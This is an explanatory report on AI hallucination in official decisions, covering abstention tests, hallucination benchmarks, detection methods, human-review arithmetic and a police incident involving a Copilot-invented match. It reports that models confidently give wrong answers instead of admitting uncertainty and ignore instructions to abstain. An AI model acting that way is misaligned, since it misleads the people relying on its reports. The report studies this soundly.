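For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but too rarely to avoid negative scores when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points. All four scored worse at those penalties than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question, which would have scored zero.

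How often smaller models abstain depends on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small, freely available models. With a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

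One possible explanation is that the models lacked information about how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon tested this by stating that probability in the prompt, but whether the models gave an answer or abstained still barely changed with the threshold.

Moon also trained one of these models to follow thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. An office that tested such a model before adding a similar instruction would have learned almost nothing about how it would behave afterwards. These were small models answering quiz questions, and the four leading models did respond to the penalty to some extent. Still, a high abstention rate in a test is weak evidence of good judgement unless the model also declines the right questions.

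### What a "hallucination rate" leaves out

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one of the most widely quoted hallucination benchmarks, which their company, Artificial Analysis, runs. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include health, law and business. A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

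*incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)*

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Multiplying the rate by the share of all questions that the model failed to answer correctly gives how often a user would get a wrong answer.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

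| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 50 |
| Not correct | 10 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 7 |
| Partly answered or declined | 4 | 43 |

Model A is the better model on these questions because it gives 40 more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though its hallucination rate is more than four times as high.

The hallucination rate becomes important when the questions get harder. If both models knew only 20% of the answers in a new field, and their rates stayed the same, Model A would be wrong on 48 questions in 100 and Model B on 11. So a buyer needs to know both a model's accuracy on the kind of question it will be asked and its hallucination rate on questions outside its knowledge.

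Other researchers define the hallucination rate differently. In its SimpleQA example, OpenAI uses the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results would give rates of about 99% and 33%.

### The scores in November 2026

On 1 November 2026, no model led on every measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The other figures in this table were calculated from the published ones.

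| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly answered or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 2% to 4% | about half or more | 4% | 46 or lower |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one rather than declining to answer. Which model is better depends on the penalty for mistakes. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores about 9 points higher per 100 questions. With a 9-point penalty for each mistake, its score would fall to about −130, while Carbon's would stay above zero. Fable 5.1 might guess less if the questions stated such a penalty.

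Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark started in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, in its strongest setting, answered 39% correctly with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about half the questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 understates the improvement.

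The improvement has come partly from models getting better at declining to answer when they don't know. In 2025 the model with the lowest hallucination rate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, answered only 16% of questions correctly. Carbon's rate is now less than half that model's, and it answers well over half the questions. Of the roughly 41 questions in every 100 that it doesn't answer correctly, it answers only about 5 wrongly. This is good evidence that some models can now recognise many gaps in their knowledge, at least on short factual questions.

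These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues tested the models on deliberately difficult questions, without a search engine, documents or other tools. They tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set challenging. A model that is wrong on 22% of such questions may do much better on routine ones. Most sources come from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, which could favour related models.

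The benchmark may also miss problems that matter more in an office. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a date or a number, so the benchmark does not test whether a model detects that a report in the warehouse worker's file belongs to someone else.

### Closer to the work itself

A caseworker who gives a model a file wants it to stick to what the file contains. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, tests this by asking models to summarise documents, then using another model to detect unsupported statements. On its original set of mostly short documents, the best models added something unsupported to fewer than 2% of summaries. In November 2025 Vectara switched to longer and more specialised documents, including legal and medical ones, and several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, added something unsupported to more than 10% of summaries.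 Newer models may do better, but the same model can clearly look safe or unsafe depending on the documents, so a low rate on short news articles may not hold for a 1,000-page disability file.

Some newer tests come closer to professional work. Artificial Analysis now runs one that uses long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers read. Another consists of 120 legal tasks and checks every finished document against its sources. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is sensible for legal work because one invented case can ruin an otherwise excellent brief.

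Letting a model search for information should help with rare facts, because it no longer has to remember them. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but note that the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search can also introduce new errors. Liu and Gao (2026) report in *Trusting the Tool* that in an earlier experiment, ClashEval, models shown a false document abandoned their own correct answer for it more than 60% of the time.

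The largest test of how AI assistants answer everyday questions using web search is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. News is a hard case because the facts change daily, and the assistants have since improved, but the study tested the ordinary products people were using at the time, with access to the web.

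Legal research tools search a database of real cases, and some sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. This is a share of all questions, so it is not comparable with the AA-Omniscience rate. Many of the hallucinated answers cited real cases that did not support the claim, which are harder to spot than invented cases because the link works.

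The tests took place in 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT all scored higher than a group of lawyers on research questions. This result supports using such tools, but it does not show whether the ones Magesh and colleagues tested have improved, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

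### How small errors add up

A low error rate per question can still produce many faulty decisions, because a decision usually depends on more than one statement. Suppose a model drafts the finding on the warehouse worker's claim in 20 steps, each extracting one fact from the file, and gets each step wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 82% of drafts would have all 20 steps right (0.99^20), and about 18% would contain at least one error. With 100 steps, about 63% would contain an error.

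If 18% of drafts were faulty, 2.2 million claims a year would produce about 400,000 faulty drafts. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date for a routine visit. To cut the share of faulty 20-step drafts to 1%, the model could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

Errors are rarely independent. A badly scanned file may cause ten mistakes in one draft, so errors affect fewer drafts than they would if they were independent. If each step has a 1% error rate, between 1% and 20% of 20-step drafts contain an error, however the errors are distributed. The share is 1% if the same drafts have errors at every step, and 20% if no draft has more than one error.

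An early mistake can also cause later ones. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes the same risk at every step. If the model invents the lifting test in step 3, it may conclude in step 12 that the claimant can do light work, and in step 20 that the agency should refuse her claim. An independent check after step 3 could prevent these later mistakes, and it would take much less work than reviewing the whole file at the end.

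### Stated confidence

The simplest way to find out whether a model is unsure is to ask it. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with a stated confidence of 90% are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain.

Calibration isn't enough, however. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a caseworker can't use those reports to decide which claims to check. The model also has to report higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

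Training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training and less well after later stages. Moon found a similar effect in all four families of small models, where the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points after developers trained the models towards answers that people prefer. When Moon asked the models to state their confidence in words or numbers, they nearly always claimed to be almost certain.

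Moon tried to correct this with further training. Two of three versions of one model then stated 29% confidence for almost every answer. This brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy, but made the individual scores useless for picking out doubtful answers. The same method worked better on another model, so the failure may come from the training set-up.

Moon also tested a less direct method, in which software shows the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability the model gives to "yes". These raw probabilities are unreliable, so Moon adjusted them using questions with known answers and had ordinary software apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. Models given the "I abstain" instruction answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. The external system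 did clearly better under the scoring rule for that threshold.

The advantage depended on having suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of quiz questions and applied them to another, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had declined every question. A benefits office would therefore need a sample of its own past claims with known right answers, and would have to repeat the adjustment when the claims changed. The sample may not have to be huge, since in one of Moon's tests at that threshold, the system lost points when Moon used 100 questions for the adjustment and gained points with 200. But finding the right answers for 200 disability claims takes far more work than for 200 quiz questions.

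### Agreement between repeated answers

Software can also run the same question through a model several times and compare the answers. A model that has found the lifting test should give 10 pounds every time, while one that is making up a figure may give 10, then 20, then 15.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on their four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they agreed, the software gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores for questions that did not mention a penalty.

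| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers, so every model looks worse with the check on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. This is the incentive problem again. GPT-5 lost 7 correct answers per 100 but avoided 30 wrong ones, which would usually be a good trade in an office where somebody can look up the declined questions.

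Two correct answers may use different words, so a computer can't just compare the text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford, deals with this in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "10 pounds" and "she can lift ten lb" form one group.
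3. The software calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups, using a measure called entropy: −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers mean 10 pounds, the entropy is 0. If five mean 10 pounds, three mean 20 and two mean 15, the entropy is about 1.03, and the software can flag the question as doubtful. In the researchers' tests, this method detected invented answers better than simpler methods.

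Both methods miss an error that the model makes every time. Even with the agreement check, the four leading models were wrong on 9% to 20% of all questions, because they gave the same wrong answer twice. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for answers that vary arbitrarily, and it cannot detect a falsehood that the model learned in training. A misfiled report could also go undetected, because the model may read it the same way all ten times, giving an entropy of 0.

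### A second model as checker

A developer can instead use a second model to check the first one's work. Checking is easier if the second model receives a specific claim and the page that should support it. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, as the research on correlated errors between models suggests, and it may treat the first model's statements as true.

Liu and Gao tested how readily models believe a source that may be wrong. They asked models from four companies to find security flaws in computer code, and supplied notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes were false. They either described a safety check that didn't exist (a false assurance) or listed an existing check as missing (a false alarm). False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often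 looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

If models behave the same way with medical records, a checker that reads "the lifting test on page 212 supports this finding" may not open page 212. This is a guess, because Liu and Gao studied only code, but it is easy to test by planting a false reference.

Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. One such instruction worked well at first but failed on new examples. Verifying each note separately against the code and then showing the model which ones were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. The equivalent for a disability claim would be to check every cited page before any person or machine reads the proposed decision. That would catch the invented lifting test but not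 anything the decision left out.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI summarises its Model Spec as saying that it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. The spec ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging when it is unsure or does not know and conveying no more or less confidence than it has.

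Training does not always make models admit uncertainty. The Model Spec already contained its advice on uncertainty when GPT-5 came out, and the AA-Omniscience instructions also stated that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. GPT-5 still answered about half the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 does much better overall, but it gives a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a request for calibrated confidence.

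The documents also leave open the hardest choice, which is how much worse to treat a wrong answer than no answer. Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking vague for this reason, and Anthropic's document gives no figure either. A model that is 80% sure should answer if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but decline if it does nine times as much. Leaving the figure open is reasonable for a general-purpose product, since a student revising for a quiz and an official deciding a disability claim need different thresholds. But the disability office then has to choose its own threshold and test on its own files whether the model keeps to it.

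## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An office that has a person review a model's work relies on that person to notice the model's errors. Reviewers catch some errors, but they also approve many others and change some correct decisions to wrong ones. Whether review helps therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is accurate enough, a competent reviewer can add more errors than she removes.

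### Two ways to miss an error

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to errors of commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a refusal based on the invented lifting test. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system did not alert her, as happens if the draft leaves out the surgeon's opinion on page 640 and she never looks for it.

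People catch some of a computer's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted its false diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, so they rejected about three-quarters, but they could check the tracing themselves. People defer to software more when its answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. An answer based on a 1,000-page disability file is very hard to verify. Gitau adds that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. All three conditions are likely in a busy benefits office.

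Omissions may also be particularly hard to spot in medical notes that software drafts from conversations, according to *For the record*, a review of such tools. The experiments below mostly test wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about omissions.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in a system's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six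 cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the gap in those cases was about twice as large.

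The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Other experiments suggest it can be worse. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below its level without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations also made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

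Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

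### People and AI together

Trials with planted errors show what people do when a system is wrong. An assessment of human review must also include cases where the system is right, because reviewers may replace some correct answers with wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

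They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The second comparison matters more to an office choosing between a reviewed system and an unreviewed one, and it varied a great deal:

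| Experiments | Combination against the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19, which could be chance |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the radiologists' results. It also implies a problem for anyone who relies on review, because reviewers would help most on the tasks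 they do better than the system, where the office has the least reason to use it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the two analyses share almost no studies and show the same pattern, which makes the pattern more credible.

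In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. On the disability claim, the model might find the medical tests and leave the examiner to judge whether the claimant can work. The experiments that divided tasks may have differed in other ways too, so this result is a reason to test such a division before relying on it.

### What a reviewer adds and removes

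The following figures are illustrative. An office makes 10,000 decisions with a system that gets 3% of them wrong. The office's reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions (the catch rate) and change 1% of the correct decisions to wrong ones (the false override rate). The second column shows the same reviewers with a better system.

| | System wrong in 3% | System wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 300 | 100 |
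| Errors that reviewers correct | 120 | 40 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 97 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 277 | 159 |

Human review removes a net 23 errors with the first system but adds a net 59 with the second. The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but the second system gives them fewer errors to catch and a slightly larger number of correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

The break-even point follows from setting the errors removed equal to the errors added. If *e* is the system's error share, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, then

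*e* × *c* = (1 − *e*) × *f*

*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Here, review reduces errors if the system is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time (0.01/0.41), and increases them if it is wrong less often.

An office could easily miss this, because its records show only that a reviewer changed a decision. With the first system, reviewers change 217 decisions. A manager who counted every change as a caught error would believe the reviewers had removed more than two-thirds of the 300 errors.

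### Break-even points for real reviewers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate these rates for real people. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

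That is a large improvement on doctors working alone. But the doctors who used CORA were wrong in 128 of the 736 decisions, while CORA was wrong in only 92. When CORA was wrong, the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases, a catch rate of 34%. When it was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644, a false override rate of 10%. The break-even error share is therefore about 24%, nearly twice CORA's actual 12.5%.

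In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one. This is the opposite of automation bias. Warning the doctors to distrust the system might have helped them resist its mistakes but made them less likely to accept its correct answers.

The same calculation works for the radiologists, if a wrong rating after a correct suggestion counts as a false override.

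| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative office | 40% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |

These experiments probably overstate how often an office reviewer would override a correct decision. Each participant had to give her own answer to a difficult question, whereas a reviewer with a stack of drafts approves most of them. But a reviewer who rarely changes anything is also likely to miss more errors. An office cannot assume a false override rate of 1% and a catch rate of 40% without measuring both on its own staff.

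Review clearly works in some settings. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. With so many errors to find, even a mediocre reviewer would have improved the notes. A doctor who dictated a note can also check the draft against her memory of what she said. The person reviewing the warehouse worker's claim has only the file, and may not have time to read it.

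### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Most decisions in the illustrative office are correct, so reviewing them all gives people thousands of chances to introduce an error. Suppose reviewers instead check only the 1,000 decisions for which the system's estimated uncertainty is highest, and these contain 180 of the 300 errors. They correct 72 of the errors and wrongly change about 8 of the 820 correct decisions. That leaves about 236 errors, compared with 277 when they review everything, and they check only a tenth as many decisions.

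Errors make up 18% of the doubtful decisions, far above the 2.4% break-even point, but only 1.3% of the other 9,000. Reviewing those 9,000 as well would correct 48 errors and add about 89.

Reviewers could also give the doubtful cases some of the time they save. If this raised their catch rate to 70%, about 182 errors would remain. But cases that are hard for a system may also be hard for people. Gitau gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a program rates as 52% likely to be one type and 48% likely to be another. A specialist might be no more certain, in which case the catch rate for such cells would be lower than for errors in general.

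Some results from Chanda and colleagues show that errors can cluster in answers without supporting citations. Three doctors each judged whether CORA's citations supported its answers to 192 questions. By majority vote, 38 answers had no supporting citation, and CORA got 13 of these wrong. It got 11 of the other 154 wrong. So about a fifth of the questions accounted for more than half of the errors. Three doctors had to check the citations for every question, so an office would need a method that takes less time.

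### When review is worth its cost

Review also costs money, and wrong decisions do different amounts of harm. If *H* is the harm from one wrong decision and *R* is the cost of one review, in the same units, review is worth having when

*H* × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*] > *R*

which is the same as

*e* > (*f* + *R*/*H*) / (*c* + *f*)

This rule can apply to one decision at a time, with *e* as the probability that the decision is wrong. Suppose a review costs $20 and a wrong decision does $2,000 of harm. The threshold is then (0.01 + 0.01)/0.41, or 4.9%, so the office should review every decision that is more than 4.9% likely to be wrong. If the system's confidence is well calibrated, these are the decisions for which its confidence is below about 95%.

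Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below the original 2.4%. If a wrong decision did $200,000 of harm, the threshold would be about 2.5%. High stakes alone therefore don't justify an ordinary review, because the errors that reviewers add are serious too. When the system seldom gets an important decision wrong, the office should either use better reviewers or accept the system's decision without review.

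The calculation changes if the reviewer's errors do less harm than the system's. Suppose reviewers may turn refusals into grants but not the reverse. Their mistakes are then wrongful payments, while the mistakes they correct are wrongful refusals. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm, and the cost of reviewing is small enough to ignore, the break-even error share is

*f* / (5*c* + *f*) = 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%

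With these numbers, the office should review refusals even if only 1% of them are wrong. This is a better reason to protect the warehouse worker than a rule that someone must sign every letter. The arithmetic doesn't affect the argument that she has a right to a human decision whatever the error rates.

Selective review misses the errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the example, the 9,000 decisions that no person sees contain 120 errors. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 1,000 decisions it chose for review would contain only about 30 errors. Reviewers would correct 12 and add about 10, leaving 298 errors overall, so the office would be paying for review that removed only about two.

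Random audits can reveal some confident errors. A sample of 500 from the 9,000 claims would contain about seven, but reviewers who catch 40% of errors would notice only about three. Auditors therefore have to decide the sampled claims again from the file, preferably without seeing the system's decision. If they find that the model misreads one hospital's forms, the office can check every claim that uses those forms. An isolated mistake outside the sample will stand unless the claimant appeals.

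### Skills that fade

The experiments described so far were too short to detect the gradual loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. These researchers cite studies that link prolonged use of AI to less critical thinking and a weaker ability to notice abnormalities, as well as early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. The lower connectivity does not establish that these people had become worse at judging an essay.

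The risk may be greater for people who never learned to do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that learners may not develop the skills they would need to correct the system. Gitau expects a similar problem in pathology, where software is supposed to relieve a shortage of specialists. If it handles the routine bone marrow samples, pathologists will see fewer ordinary cells and may lose some of the visual skill they need to recognise a mistake. This seems plausible, but Gitau offers no measurements, and the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues does not cover long-term effects on skill.

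Even a moderate drop in the reviewers' catch rate, from 40% to 20%, would raise the illustrative office's break-even error share to 4.8%. With the system that is wrong 3% of the time, the reviewers would correct 60 errors and add 97, so review would do harm instead of a little good. The office's procedures would look the same on paper, so it would have to test its reviewers regularly on cases with known answers to detect the change.

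### What makes review better

A reviewer who decides before seeing the system's answer has her own view to compare with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did clearly better, by 8.9 points.

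This is weak evidence against deciding first. The researchers had not planted errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so the doctors usually gained by following it. Deciding first should help most when the system is wrong, which this trial was not designed to test. But it does not fully protect against the system's errors. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and they still gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

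The order also affected the model's answers. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses still appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. An office that wants two independent opinions should get the model's opinion before giving it the examiner's.

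Deciding first added about a minute per case in this trial. When Everett and colleagues excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, it added a minute and a half. The difference was small because both groups had to work through the case. In an office whose reviewers now only approve drafts, deciding first would take nearly as much time as having a person decide every claim, so it is practical mainly for doubtful claims.

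How well checking sources guards against hallucination depends on who chooses the sources. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases in which a doctor was right and CORA was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. But it is worrying that doctors so often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

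Citations also helped doctors correct mistakes. Doctors who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time when none did. But the system had selected the passages, and the software had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. A better check of the warehouse worker's claim would be to search the original file for any lifting test, including one that contradicts the draft. None of these experiments measured how many more errors such a search would catch, and it could take hours on a long file.

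Warnings about particular answers have shown some benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. The extra ratings require few resources, but they will mislead reviewers when all the models make the same mistake.

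Planted errors are more certain to be useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. If an office plants 100 errors and reviewers correct 40, their catch rate is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. The office also needs the false override rate, which is how often reviewers change correct decisions, and it can't get that from planted errors. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.6 percentage points, it would have to check what reviewers did with around 1,000 decisions known to be correct. Most of the expense is in establishing that those decisions are correct. The office must also make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant. These trials did not test whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some errors are planted.

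The trials did not vary workload either, but they suggest how long careful work takes. The doctors who saw the AI first spent about ten and a half minutes on each case. At that speed, a person could review about 45 cases in eight hours, so an office with 300 a day would need six or seven reviewers instead of one. *For the record* gives an average of 4.5 minutes for editing a draft medical note, or about 107 notes a day. Selective review could allow more time per case. If the system referred only the 30 most doubtful of the 300 cases, one reviewer would have 16 minutes for each.

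A reviewer must also be able to stop a decision. If she notices the invented lifting test but cannot stop the letter, the error still goes out. But having that authority does not ensure that she will notice errors. The doctors in these trials were free to reject the AI's advice and often followed it when it was wrong, though the trials did not compare reviewers with different levels of authority. Whether reviewers would check harder if they had to answer for mistakes is a separate question.

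An office can give reviewers this authority and still limit the errors they add by having a second person check only the decisions they want to change. In the illustrative office with the 3% system, she would check 217 cases, which adds about 2% to the work. Suppose she judges 80% of these changes correctly, without knowing who proposed them or why. She would approve 96 of the 120 correct changes and 19 of the 97 wrong ones, leaving about 223 errors instead of 277. The affected claimants would wait a little longer for their letters.

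## Hallucinations that reached real decisions

Police staff, lawyers, judges' assistants and consultants have put hallucinated statements into official reports and rulings. Somebody was responsible for checking each document, and anyone could have disproved many of the statements online in minutes. In several of these incidents people skipped the check, whereas the doctors in the experiments considered each case before they accepted the AI's advice.

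### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. West Midlands Police had recommended keeping them out, mainly because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. In a report for a meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, reports that somebody at the force traced the statement to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that MPs later saw confidential evidence that some of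 the force's main claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot.

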